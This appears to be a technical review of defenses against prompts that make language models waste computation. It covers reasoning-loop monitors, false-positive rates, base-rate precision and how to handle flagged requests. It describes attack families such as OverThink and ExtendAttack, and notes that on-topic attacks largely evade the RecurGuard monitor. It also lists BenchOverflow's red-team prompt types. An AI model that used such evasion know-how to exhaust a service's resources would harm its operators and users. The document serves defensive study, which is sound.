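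*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that PUMA was tested on mathematics, science and programming tasks. The paper's own comparison of early-stopping methods also uses ordinary questions, so none of these results shows what would happen with Chatter Attack. PUMA might recognise the model's repeated self-doubt as redundant, but the attack could also keep the answer from settling, and then the second check would fail.

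Aziz and Kibria (2026), in *RecurGuard*, did test a reasoning monitor against attacks. RecurGuard divides the reasoning into chunks of 64 words and converts each chunk into a vector, as SHIELD does with prompts. It then calculates three signals:

- **Recurrence** is the share of the last 20 chunks that closely resemble the current one.
- **Volume growth** is the change in the average distance between recent chunks when the current one joins them. It is near zero or negative when the reasoning covers no new ground.
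- **Task progress** is the chunk's similarity to the user's question minus its highest similarity to any earlier chunk.

RecurGuard stops generation when all three signals cross their thresholds in three consecutive chunks. The threshold for task progress is −0.738. A chunk with a similarity of 0.15 to the question and 0.92 to an earlier chunk scores −0.77, which is below the threshold, so it counts as suspicious. In one test, task progress alone did as well as all three signals together.

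On a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, RecurGuard caught 99 of 100 OverThink attacks and 46 of 50 ExtendAttack prompts, which make the model decode an encoded question before it can answer. Stopping the OverThink attacks early saved about 92 percent of the output tokens. RecurGuard flagged none of 150 benign reading-comprehension questions, so its false-positive rate on such questions is probably below 2.5 percent. It also flagged 1 of 100 programming problems and none of 100 mathematics problems or 100 news summaries, although Aziz and Kibria had used 30 examples of each of these three types to set the thresholds.

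Two rules based on output length caught all of these attacks, but they also flagged 69 and 80 percent of the benign programming answers. Their thresholds came from short question-answering outputs, so a length rule calibrated on code would do better. Still, these results show that a length threshold can cause false positives when a service's users do different kinds of work.

### Loops and overthinking need different treatment

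Stopping a real loop does users very little harm. *EMO* (2026), which uses a loop detector to speed up tests on mathematics problems, found that looping responses were almost always wrong, so ending them early hardly changed accuracy.

Legitimate requests can also make a model loop, so a loop doesn't prove that anyone attacked the service. Duan and colleagues gave models 700 difficult arithmetic and logic tasks, such as long division and route planning. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 derivative looped on 62 percent of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on looped on 5.3 percent. Flagging a student who asked for long division would be a false positive, even though the loop would probably have kept the student from getting an answer.

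Overthinking is riskier to interrupt because the model may still be correcting a mistake. Asking the model how confident it is may not be a reliable way to decide whether to stop it. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and that their overconfidence grows as they reason for longer.

More reasoning doesn't always help the user, though. Nguyen and colleagues found that answers could become less accurate at later stopping points, by more than random variation would explain. They also found that models sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer after a forced stop, which reduces the computation saved.

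RecurGuard also misses more attacks when they keep the model close to its task. In this test, OverThink mostly caused unbounded drift, because the model worked on an unrelated puzzle and gave no usable answer in 98 percent of cases. When Aziz and Kibria used a puzzle on the same topic as the user's question, recall fell to 21 percent, although outputs were still 11.9 times their normal length. RecurGuard never detected an attack that stayed close to the user's task, but that attack made outputs only 2.2 times as long as normal.

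RecurGuard also needs the full reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, where customers could see only a summary, it caught 5 of 30 attacks. This is mainly a problem for companies that rent a model, since a provider can read its own model's reasoning.

### Outputs that repeat by design

Some people want repetitive outputs. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the digits 142857 forever, so a correct answer to 100 places would look like a loop. If each digit is one token, the exact-repetition rule would flag it after 18 digits.

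Generated data raises the same problem. In one of the attacks Yu and colleagues found, GPT-4o-mini wrote one database insertion command after another. A developer who needs 200 rows of test data might ask for the same kind of output. The ShareGPT prompts may include a few such requests, but Yu and colleagues don't report a separate false-positive rate for them.

Aziz and Kibria tested a check based on data compression, which works because repetitive text compresses well, and it flagged 27 percent of benign programming answers. RecurGuard did much better, partly because it checks only the reasoning. It would therefore not flag a long table in the final answer, but it would also miss an attack that causes a loop there.

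Many services already discourage repetition by lowering the scores of tokens that have appeared before. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) point out that this stops loops only when the penalty is strong enough to damage formatting and fluency too. Their alternative lowers a token's score only if the token would continue an exact copy of earlier text, and it exempts formatting tokens. The exemption should protect the layout of a table, but the method could still corrupt the decimal expansion of 1/7, whose digits repeat.

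An operator could reduce false positives by comparing the output with the request. If the user asked for 200 rows, the detector could start looking for a loop at row 201. An attacker could ask for a million rows, so the service would still need an output limit.

### Waiting for more evidence

The loop detector in *EMO* starts checking once an output exceeds 4,000 tokens, and stops generation if each of the last three 200-token windows contains very few new tokens compared with a 400-token baseline. It caught 97 percent of loops and had no false positives on the set used to calibrate it. Stopping at 4,000 tokens cuts the maximum output by 76 percent when the limit is 16,384 tokens, but by only 2 percent with the 4,096-token limit in many of the attack tests.

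To illustrate the effect of a shorter wait, suppose a detector checks each 200-token window. It always recognises a loop, but has a 5 percent chance of mistaking an ordinary window for one. The attack starts to loop at token 200 and would continue to token 4,096 if not stopped. The benign answer has 3,000 tokens, or 15 windows, and mistakes in different windows are independent.

| Suspicious windows required in a row | Chance of stopping the benign answer | Attack stops at token | Output saved |
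|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 400 | 90% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 600 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 800 | 80% |

At 0.028 seconds per token, each extra window adds 5.6 seconds of generation to every attack. Requiring two or three windows is worth the delay here, because acting on the first window would stop more than half of the benign long answers.

The calculation is too optimistic for outputs that repeat by design, because the detector's mistakes on them aren't independent. If one window of a 200-row table looks like a loop, the next probably will too. If each window has a 95 percent chance of looking suspicious, the chance that the first three all do is 0.95³, or 86 percent, so the detector would probably stop the table at token 600. Waiting for a fourth or fifth window would use more computation on real attacks and do little to reduce the chance of stopping the table.

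## Ordinary requests that use as much computation as attacks

The detectors described so far work best when attacks produce much longer or more repetitive outputs than benign requests do. That is the case on some services, but on others benign requests regularly produce answers longer than 4,096 tokens, the limit in many of the attack tests.

### How long ordinary answers are

Most answers are short. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published records of 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. The totals give an average of 5,847 input tokens and 412 output tokens per request. Most outputs had between 10 and 1,000 tokens, and the monthly median fell from a few hundred to under 100. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.48 billion requests to another platform and found that for every task, most outputs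 had no more than 300 tokens, though a minority were much longer.

Services differ a lot, however. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for Microsoft's Azure coding services and OpenThoughts, a dataset of hard questions in mathematics, programming and science. *TraceLab* (2026) covers 43 people who used the coding agents Claude and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. It counts tokens per step, where a step is one call to the model.

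| Requests | Input tokens | Average output tokens | Upper end of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform | 5,847 on average | 412 | Mostly below 1,000 |
| Azure coding services | 2,556 on average | 23 | Longest 3,500 |
| Codex, per step | Median 115,584 from cache, 886 new | 415 (median 184) | 90th percentile 939, 99th percentile 3,508 |
| Claude, per step | Median 126,180 from cache, 857 new | 690 (median 252) | 90th percentile 1,671, 99th percentile 6,571 |
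| OpenThoughts questions | 246 on average | 11,600 | Longest 16,800 |

On the Azure services, a threshold of 4,000 output tokens would catch any attack that reaches 4,096 and flag none of the requests in the trace. With the Claude agent, the same threshold would flag more than 1 percent of the 140,338 steps in the trace. That is at least 1,400 steps, or about one for every two sessions, so a reputation score based on output length would soon penalize many developers.

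An operator also can't assume that the answer to an ordinary request will end by a particular length. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ServeGen* that output lengths on Alibaba's cloud service mostly follow an exponential distribution. In an exponential distribution with an average of m tokens, the share of outputs longer than x tokens is e^(−x/m), so an answer that has reached 2,000 tokens has, on average, as many tokens left as one that has reached 200.

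The exponential curve can also underestimate the number of long answers. With Claude's average of 690 tokens per step, it puts the 99th percentile at about 3,200 tokens, less than half the real figure. An operator who used the curve to set a threshold would flag more honest users than expected.

The attacks in earlier sections produced average outputs of 850 to more than 18,000 tokens. The OpenThoughts average of 11,600 tokens falls between RL-GOAL's average on Phi-3-mini and Chatter Attack's on R1-7b. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different models, but the output lengths of ordinary requests and attacks almost certainly overlap.

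The ratio of input to output doesn't separate the two classes either. In real traffic, prompts are usually longer than answers. *Preble* (2024) reports an average ratio of 4 to 1 for chat on Azure and 92 to 1 for programming. But the invented benign average used earlier to illustrate the tendency index had short prompts. With the input and output averages from Nixon and colleagues, and the same speed and memory as before, the attack's tendency score falls from 0.93 to −0.27. The index would then correctly mark the attack as abnormal, but the legitimate long report would score almost the same, at −0.26.

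### Plain requests for too much text

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measured how much text models produce when a prompt in plain language asks for an excessive amount. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and six small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with a limit of 5,000 output tokens. Each model received nine types of prompt, with 100 prompts per type, and was given each prompt four times. For comparison, it received 100 ordinary prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The last two columns of the table show how often two of the models refused.

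| Type | What the prompt asks for | Effect on output | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit forced length | A very large stated number of words or items | Often reaches the limit | 10% | 28% |
| Tokenizer stress | Text that takes unusually many tokens to write | Often reaches the limit | 12% | 36% |
| Quote | The full text of a long public-domain work | Some very long outputs | 5% | 81% |
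| Infinite generation | Text with no end | Some very long outputs | 10% | 8% |
| Recursive details | A list with several layers of detail for each item | Some very long outputs | 1% | 1% |
| Change forms | A long work in another format or language | Moderate increase | 6% | 39% |
| Implicit large enumeration | Every member of a huge category | Moderate increase | 73% | 88% |
| Roleplay simulation | A long scene between characters | Moderate increase | 1% | 0.3% |
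| Stepwise explanation | Every step of a long procedure | Moderate increase | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary prompts | Everyday questions and tasks | Used for comparison | 3% | 3% |

A refusal doesn't always save computation. Several models, including GPT-5, sometimes declined a request and then wrote nearly 5,000 tokens of explanation or partial answer. For a notable share of prompts, the output length of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Llama models also varied by more than 1,000 tokens between runs.

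The benchmark doesn't show how often people send such requests, because GPT-4o wrote its prompts. Feiglin and colleagues told the model to act as a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. They note that students and people curious about a model's limits send similar requests. Some of the prompt types are also reasonable in moderation. For example, a literature student might want several interpretations of each book on a reading list, which has the same form as a recursive-details prompt.

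Feiglin and colleagues write that answers to ordinary prompts rarely exceeded any of their thresholds, the lowest of which was 1,000 tokens. Their figures contradict this for GPT-5, whose answers to these prompts averaged 1,933 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,066. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far below its average, at least 43 percent of those answers must have been longer than 1,000 tokens. The averages for Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were only 310 and 647 tokens.

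### Long reasoning without an attacker

Reasoning models can write far more than a question needs even when nobody is attacking them. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of long, repetitive reasoning about sums as simple as 2 + 3. In a milder example, QwQ-32b averaged 991 tokens on unaltered GSM8K problems.

Hidden reasoning also makes up much of the output in ordinary traffic. Xiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could average four times the length of its answers. Reasoning accounted for 41 percent of Codex's output tokens in the *TraceLab* data.

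Much of this reasoning may be necessary. Feiglin and colleagues repeated the ordinary prompts with a reminder to be concise, which gives a rough test of how much of the output is unnecessary. GPT-5's average output fell by 29 percent, from 1,933 to 1,365 tokens, while the share of fully correct answers went from 93.2 to 94.2 percent. About 570 tokens per answer therefore added nothing to correctness, as graded by a language model. Claude Sonnet's output fell by 64 percent, but its share of fully correct answers also fell, from 90.2 to 76.8 percent.

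A detector that treats unnecessary tokens as a sign of an attack would therefore flag some people only because the model is wordy.

### Six hard cases

Suppose a writer asks for a 4,000-word chapter of a novel. The answer would take about 5,300 tokens, and the prompt might have fewer than 100, so the request's resource use looks like that of a short attack prompt. A loop detector would probably let the chapter through, as it would most AutoDoS outputs. Only the writer can really judge whether the chapter is useful. The request gives no reason to suspect bad intent, and the models in BenchOverflow almost never refused to write long scenes.

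A long translation can have a higher consumption score than an attack. With the invented benign average, translating a 5,000-token document into a text of the same length scores 18.8, compared with 15.4 for the attack. Very long inputs are also normal for some users. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found chatbot conversations that filled the 8,192-token maximum from the first message, possibly for summaries or code analysis. Usefulness is easier to check for a translation than for a novel, because the output should follow the source passage by passage and end when the source ends. The source also gives an innocent reason for the length, though an attacker could paste in a document too.

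A request for a difficult proof may be impossible to distinguish from an attack. The olympiad problems that Shi and colleagues replayed led to outputs about as long as those from the ReasoningBomb attack. According to Li and colleagues, some earlier attackers sent olympiad-level problems to make models write at length. The answer may be correct and useful in either case, so the requests differ only in whether the sender wants it.

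A code change across a whole repository spreads its computation over many calls. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) gives token counts for Claude agents that wrote scripts for a molecular simulation program, which is probably a smaller job. Each task took 43 to 60 turns and 15,344 to 63,948 output tokens, and the agent reread between 0.74 and 1.16 million tokens from the cache. The average turn produced at most 1,163 output tokens, so a detector that scores each call separately would flag nothing. A detector that totals the tokens across calls, as an operator must do to catch tool-call chaining, could flag the developer. Running the project's tests would show whether the change works, but a hijacked agent could pass them and still do extra work for an attacker, so the operator would also need to check whether each tool call was related to the task.

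A developer who asks for 200 test cases at 40 tokens each needs 8,000 tokens of output, and much of it will look alike. The request resembles the explicit-forced-length prompts in BenchOverflow. A program can measure the output's usefulness by running the tests and counting duplicates. Many duplicates wouldn't show bad intent, though, since the model may have been unable to write 200 distinct tests.

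The hardest case is a request for a 400-page novel in one reply from someone who doesn't know about output limits. Protect AI describes such prompts as "deliberately engineered to exhaust the LLM's resources", but nothing in the request's wording establishes that intent. The model would write until it reached the limit, and the user would get only a fragment of the book. The heavy resource use and the nearly useless output both suggest an attack, although the request is benign. A detector that relies on the usefulness of the output can also miss a real attack such as OverThink, which usually leaves the user with a correct answer.

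### Why the signature is not enough

Better measurements can't distinguish the attacker from the student in the olympiad example. If both send the same problem to the same model under the same conditions, their outputs and resource use follow the same probability distribution, so a detector that uses only the prompt, output and resource use will flag both equally often. If it catches 90 percent of the attacker's copies of the problem, it will also flag 90 percent of the students' copies.

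The pattern of resource use alone can therefore distinguish attacks from ordinary requests only where ordinary outputs are much shorter than attack outputs, as on the Azure coding services. It can't do so reliably on services that offer reasoning models, coding agents or long-form writing. Those services need evidence about the sender or about what happens to the output.

#### Account history

A detector could compare each request with the same account's past requests instead of with the average for the whole service. A translator who always needs long outputs would then be less likely to be flagged, while an account that suddenly starts reaching the limit would stand out. Xiang and colleagues found that the busiest clients of one Alibaba model had fairly stable input and output lengths over 48 hours, which suggests the comparison would work for them.

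Comparing requests with an account's history would work less well for users who send relatively few requests, as most did in the data from Nixon and colleagues. It would also work less well for some large clients. At Alibaba, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests to one model. Such a client can be an application with many users, and one attacker among them might barely change the account's averages.

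Heavy use is not suspicious in itself. In *SMetric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed two hours of traffic from a commercial coding-agent product and found that a quarter of the sessions used more than 80 percent of the tokens. They also note that requests from agents carry no session identifier and may arrive through proxies that hide their source, which makes it harder to link requests into a history.

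#### Repetition across accounts

A student needs the proof of a theorem once or a few times. If 100 new accounts each request the same proof five times, an attack becomes more likely, although the senders could also be a class with the same homework. Researchers who test length predictors also repeat requests without meaning harm.

Nixon and colleagues saw many users become active on one model within the same period, and suggest that some people may use several accounts to stay under the platform's limits. Splitting an attack this way would hide it from a detector that scores each account separately. Timing could help connect the accounts, but legitimate applications can also cause coordinated traffic.

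The detector would have to ignore text that agent programs add automatically, or thousands of developers who use the same agent could look like one coordinated attacker. Wang and colleagues found that requests from the same agent program share a template, and that these shared system prompts accounted for 18 to 20 percent of the cached computation the server could reuse.

#### Usefulness of the output

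The sender's next request may show whether anyone is using the output. Coding agents include earlier outputs in their follow-up requests, usually within a couple of minutes. An account that repeatedly generates outputs up to the limit and never refers to any of them might be discarding them. But a novelist who copies each chapter into a document would look the same, so this is weak evidence unless something else points to an attack.

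An operator could also ask a language model to rate the output. Feiglin and colleagues had a model rate answers for completeness on a three-point scale, and human reviewers largely agreed with the ratings in a sample of 100. The rating takes extra computation, and an operator relying on it would still misjudge the person who asked for a 400-page novel.

Testing any of this requires the text of real conversations, but most provider traces contain token counts without the text. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents 1 million ChatGPT conversations collected with the users' consent. Researchers could select the requests for long answers and run them on a current model to build the kind of benign test set that the PD3F and SHIELD evaluations lacked.

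## Why the false-positive rate decides whether a detector can be deployed

Tests of detectors often use similar numbers of attacks and benign requests. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than true ones.

### From test results to real traffic

Precision, the share of flagged requests that are attacks, depends on three quantities: the detector's recall r, its false-positive rate f, and the base rate b, which is the share of all incoming requests that are attacks. Correctly flagged attacks make up r × b of all requests, and wrongly flagged benign requests make up f × (1 − b). Bayes' rule then gives:

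Precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, a base rate of 0.1 percent. Its detector has a recall of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

- It flags 990 of the 1,000 attacks.
- It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign requests.
- Its precision is 990 ÷ 10,980, or 9 percent.

About ten in every eleven flags are wrong. At two minutes per review, checking one day's flags would take 366 hours, a full day's work for about 46 people working eight hours each. The detector still classifies 99 percent of all requests correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time, because only 0.1 percent of requests are attacks.

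This detector flags attacks at 99 times the rate it flags benign requests, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by 99. But those odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 10.

Raising recall to 100 percent would increase precision only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. The operator would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent to reach 50 percent precision, and to about 0.01 percent to reach 90 percent. The table shows precision for other combinations, with recall fixed at 99 percent.

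| Base rate | False-positive rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 30% | 89% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The bottom row corresponds to a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, where even a 5 percent false-positive rate looks acceptable. In the Resource Index test on Mistral-7B, precision against AutoDoS was 95 percent. If that test used equal numbers, precision would fall below 2 percent when only 0.1 percent of requests are attacks. At the same base rate, RecurrentDetector, with an average recall of 82.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.6 percent, would have a precision of about 3 percent.

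### How rare attacks are

The base rate of 0.1 percent is an assumption. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how common resource-exhausting prompts are in real traffic. The share of bot messages in the Bing Copilot data, 28 percent, can't replace that measurement, because many of those messages would have used very little computation.

The argument comes from research on detecting intrusions into computer networks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries. Only 20 entries a day would then be evidence of an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its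 alarms would be real. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

Axelsson also considered how false alarms affect the people who have to respond to them. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

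He compared his target with published test results and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, including two that flagged unusual behaviour, as the Resource Index does. Detectors that looked for signs of known attacks sometimes came close to the target, but he doubted how well those results would carry over to real networks.

His base rate was a guess too, and he called for real measurements. An operator can get a rough lower limit on the base rate by reviewing a random sample of flagged requests and multiplying the precision in that sample by the share of all requests that the detector flags. In the example, 9 percent of 1.1 percent is 0.1 percent. The estimate leaves out attacks that the detector misses, and the reviewers have to guess what each sender wanted.

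### What a test with no false positives proves

A detector may flag no benign requests in a test because the test was small. If the true false-positive rate is f and the test contains n independent benign requests, the chance of flagging none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is approximately 3 ÷ n.

The table shows this bound for several test sizes. The last column shows the precision if the actual false-positive rate equaled the bound, assuming 99 percent recall and a 0.1 percent base rate.

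| Benign requests tested, none flagged | Upper bound on false-positive rate | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 91% |

In their tests of PD3F under load, Zhang and colleagues simulated ten benign users who sent five requests each. If their detection tests also used 50 benign requests, the true false-positive rate for models that showed none could be anywhere from zero to nearly 6 percent.

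The 100 prompts used to set SHIELD's similarity threshold are too few to support Sivaroopan and colleagues' claim that it provides "strong correctness guarantees for normal users". Even if the threshold produced no false positives on 100 new benign prompts, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 3 percent, and that bound would cover only the first of SHIELD's three stages. If each stage wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of benign requests, SHIELD would reject 0.3 percent of them.

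To support a claim that a detector's false-positive rate is at most 0.1 percent, an operator needs to test it on about 3,000 benign requests with no false positives. If the detector flags one of them, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 0.16 percent, and the operator would need about 4,700 benign requests with no more than one false positive to support the original claim.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and even a random sample of real traffic may contain too few requests for long reports. If these requests make up 2 percent of traffic, a sample of 3,000 includes about 60. Even if the detector flags none of them, the upper bound on their false-positive rate is 4.9 percent.

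The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause mistakes. Attackers can provoke false positives to lock other users out. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed this for harmful-content filters. The 2026 attack that makes guard models reason for longer could lock users out in the same way wherever a service rejects prompts that its guard takes too long to judge.

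### One user's chance of a false alarm

Even a small false-positive rate matters because it applies to every benign request. At a rate of 0.1 percent, someone who sends 50 benign requests a day has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, of at least one false alarm that day, and a 63 percent chance over 20 working days. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance is about 40 percent on a single day.

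The risk of a false alarm builds up much faster with coding agents than in chat. In the molecular simulation study described earlier, each task took 43 to 60 turns. If a detector checks every turn with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of a false alarm during one task is 4 to 6 percent, about the same as for a full day of chat. A false alarm halfway through could also waste the work the agent has done.

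These figures assume that false positives fall on users at random, but they are likely to fall repeatedly on people whose ordinary work looks like an attack. Suppose every user sends 50 requests a day, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, and all the false positives fall on 2 percent of users. Those users face a rate of 5 percent, so each of them has a 92 percent chance of at least one false positive a day. The other 98 percent have none, which keeps the service's average low.

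A detector that checks an answer repeatedly as the model writes it needs an even lower false-positive rate per check. If it checks an answer in 15 windows, it can wrongly flag only about 1 window in 15,000 to keep the false-positive rate for the whole answer at 0.1 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

### False positives on production traffic

No one seems to have published a false-positive rate, measured on live traffic, for a defense against resource-exhausting prompts. The closest comparison is a system from Anthropic that blocks jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to recognise dangerous requests and answers, such as instructions for chemical weapons. They generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026)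 describes the successor.

| Version | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Claude.ai | About 44% refused |
| Improved version, 2025 | Claude.ai | About 1.74% false positives |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Successor, 2026 | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% flagged |

The prototype shows that a strong detector can be unusable. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no outside tester found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But Sharma and colleagues called its refusal rates on ordinary traffic impractically high. They then reduced false positives by adding many more kinds of permitted content to the list and adjusting the thresholds. For the chemical-weapons version, they set limits on the false-positive rate and chose the thresholds that caught the most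 jailbreaks within those limits. This version still blocked more than 95 percent of new jailbreak attempts in a test, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers.

The increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase was also more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would see more refusals than the average user.

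Cunningham and colleagues ran the successor on production traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the system evaluates real requests without acting on its decisions. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests, including any real attacks, so its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05 percent. Its precision is unknown because they don't report how many flags were mistakes. The system detected this kind of attack in at most 1 of every 2,000 requests. That is weak evidence of how common resource-exhausting prompts are, but it makes a base rate of 0.1 percent seem a reasonable guess for a service that isn't under heavy attack.

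A false-positive rate measured on public data may not match the rate in production. An earlier version, set to refuse 0.1 percent of the WildChat conversations, refused only 0.038 percent of production traffic. Another service's production rate could just as easily be higher than its test rate.

If 0.1 percent of prompts were built to exhaust a model's computation, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent and a recall of 99 percent would have a precision of 66 percent. But a false-positive rate that low may be harder to achieve than it was for jailbreaks, because many honest users need long answers, while few need detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon.

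### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Even a detector whose flags are mostly wrong can be worth using if stopping an attack saves much more than a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is an attack, S the saving from stopping an attack, and H the harm from stopping a benign request. Acting on the flag is worthwhile when:

p × S > (1 − p) × H

Equivalently, p must be greater than H ÷ (S + H). When p is 9 percent, as in the first example, S must be more than about ten times H.

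Adding up savings and harms over all requests gives the highest acceptable false-positive rate:

f < r × (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (S ÷ H)

The table applies both formulas to three invented cases, with a recall of 99 percent and a base rate of 0.1 percent. The ten-cent saving is roughly the price of a 10,000-token answer from Claude Sonnet 5.

| Response | Saving per attack | Harm per mistake | Lowest probability worth acting on | Highest acceptable false-positive rate |
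|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request, saving only its own computation | $0.10 | $1 | 91% | 0.01% |
| Ask the sender to confirm that they want a long answer | $0.10 | $0.005 | 5% | 2% |
| Refuse the request when the server is nearly overloaded | $20 | $1 | 5% | 2% |

A false-positive rate of 1 percent is about 100 times too high in the first case but acceptable in the other two, although the second case assumes that the attacker's program doesn't reply. Blocking an attack saves more when a server is nearly overloaded, because one more attack could delay many people. An operator could therefore reasonably use a stricter detector at those times than when the server has spare capacity.

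The saving also depends on when the detector flags a request. The Resource Index scores only finished answers, so it saves no computation on the flagged request itself.

Where possible, the operator should estimate p for each request from that request's own score. A detector with an average precision of 9 percent may be much more precise on the requests with the most extreme scores, and the operator could refuse only those requests.

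The operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in detecting break-ins. When few users are hackers, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative.

A simple way to gather more evidence is to require two flags from the same account before acting. Suppose 0.1 percent of accounts send only attacks, the rest send only benign requests, and the detector has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes. The probability that an account is hostile is then 9 percent after one flag and 91 percent after two in a row. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, since a novelist whose request for one chapter triggers a false alarm is likely to trigger another with the next.

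### When the false-positive rate matters less

A low false-positive rate is essential when attacks are rare and the service responds to alerts by refusing requests or banning accounts. It matters less during a heavy attack. Axelsson acknowledged that his argument would weaken if intrusions reached about 30 percent of activity, though he noted that the network would then be in serious trouble. At that base rate, a detector with a recall of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent has a precision of 98 percent.

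Recall becomes more important when attacks are common. If 300,000 of a million requests are attacks, reducing recall from 99 to 90 percent lets through another 27,000 attacks, while raising the false-positive rate from 1 to 2 percent wrongly flags another 7,000 requests. At a given false-positive rate, an honest request is as likely to be flagged as when attacks are rare, but without the detector, the service may barely work for its sender.

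The base rate can also rise sharply for a few minutes. In the ThinkTrap test, 80 prompts sent at ten a minute overloaded a small server. The same 80 prompts, sent to a service with a million benign requests a day, would make up less than 0.01 percent of the day's traffic but 1.4 percent of the traffic during those eight minutes. A detector with a recall of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would normally flag about 56 requests in eight minutes. During the attack, it would flag about 135, and 59 percent of them would be attacks. An operator could therefore ignore isolated flags and act when their number suddenly rises.

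False positives also do little harm if a flag only triggers a closer check. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. That would be far too high a refusal rate, but the second stage flagged only about 1 in 110 of those exchanges, and the users behind the rest would have noticed little or nothing. This works well only if the two stages make different mistakes. If both flag requests for long reports as attacks, the second check won't help the people who make those requests.

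For resource-exhausting prompts, the detector's own computation can limit deployment more than its false positives do. Suppose 0.1 percent of requests are attacks, and each attack uses 100 times as much computation as a benign request. Attacks then account for about 9 percent of all computation. The chemical-weapons classifiers from 2025 added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. A detector that adds that much would use more computation than it could save, even if it caught every attack and had no false positives, although it might still prevent delays at busy times. Cunningham and colleagues name both refusals and computation as obstacles to deploying the 2025 classifiers, and their final system uses 3.5 percent as much computation as the previous generation.

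## What the service does with a flagged request

How much a false positive hurts an honest user depends on what the service does with the flagged request. The table compares five responses by their effects on the invented 3,000-token report from earlier sections and on an attack.

| Response | What the person who wanted the report loses | What the attacker still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer | No output |
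| Delay | Time, though the answer is complete | The full output, later |
| Shorten | The end of the answer | Output up to the cap |
| Charge | About three cents at Claude Sonnet 5's prices | The full output, if somebody pays |
| Send to a human reviewer | Minutes or hours, and some privacy | No output unless the reviewer approves |

Refusing a flagged request saves the most computation, but it also does the most harm when the flag is wrong. With SHIELD, a mistake at any one stage is enough to leave an honest user without an answer.

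Delaying a flagged request harms the user much less when the server has spare capacity, because even a request at the back of a short queue runs soon. Shortening the response can be a poor compromise. If a report stops three quarters of the way through, the server has done most of the work and the user may have nothing usable. Many users would then ask the model to continue, and the server would have to generate the rest anyway.

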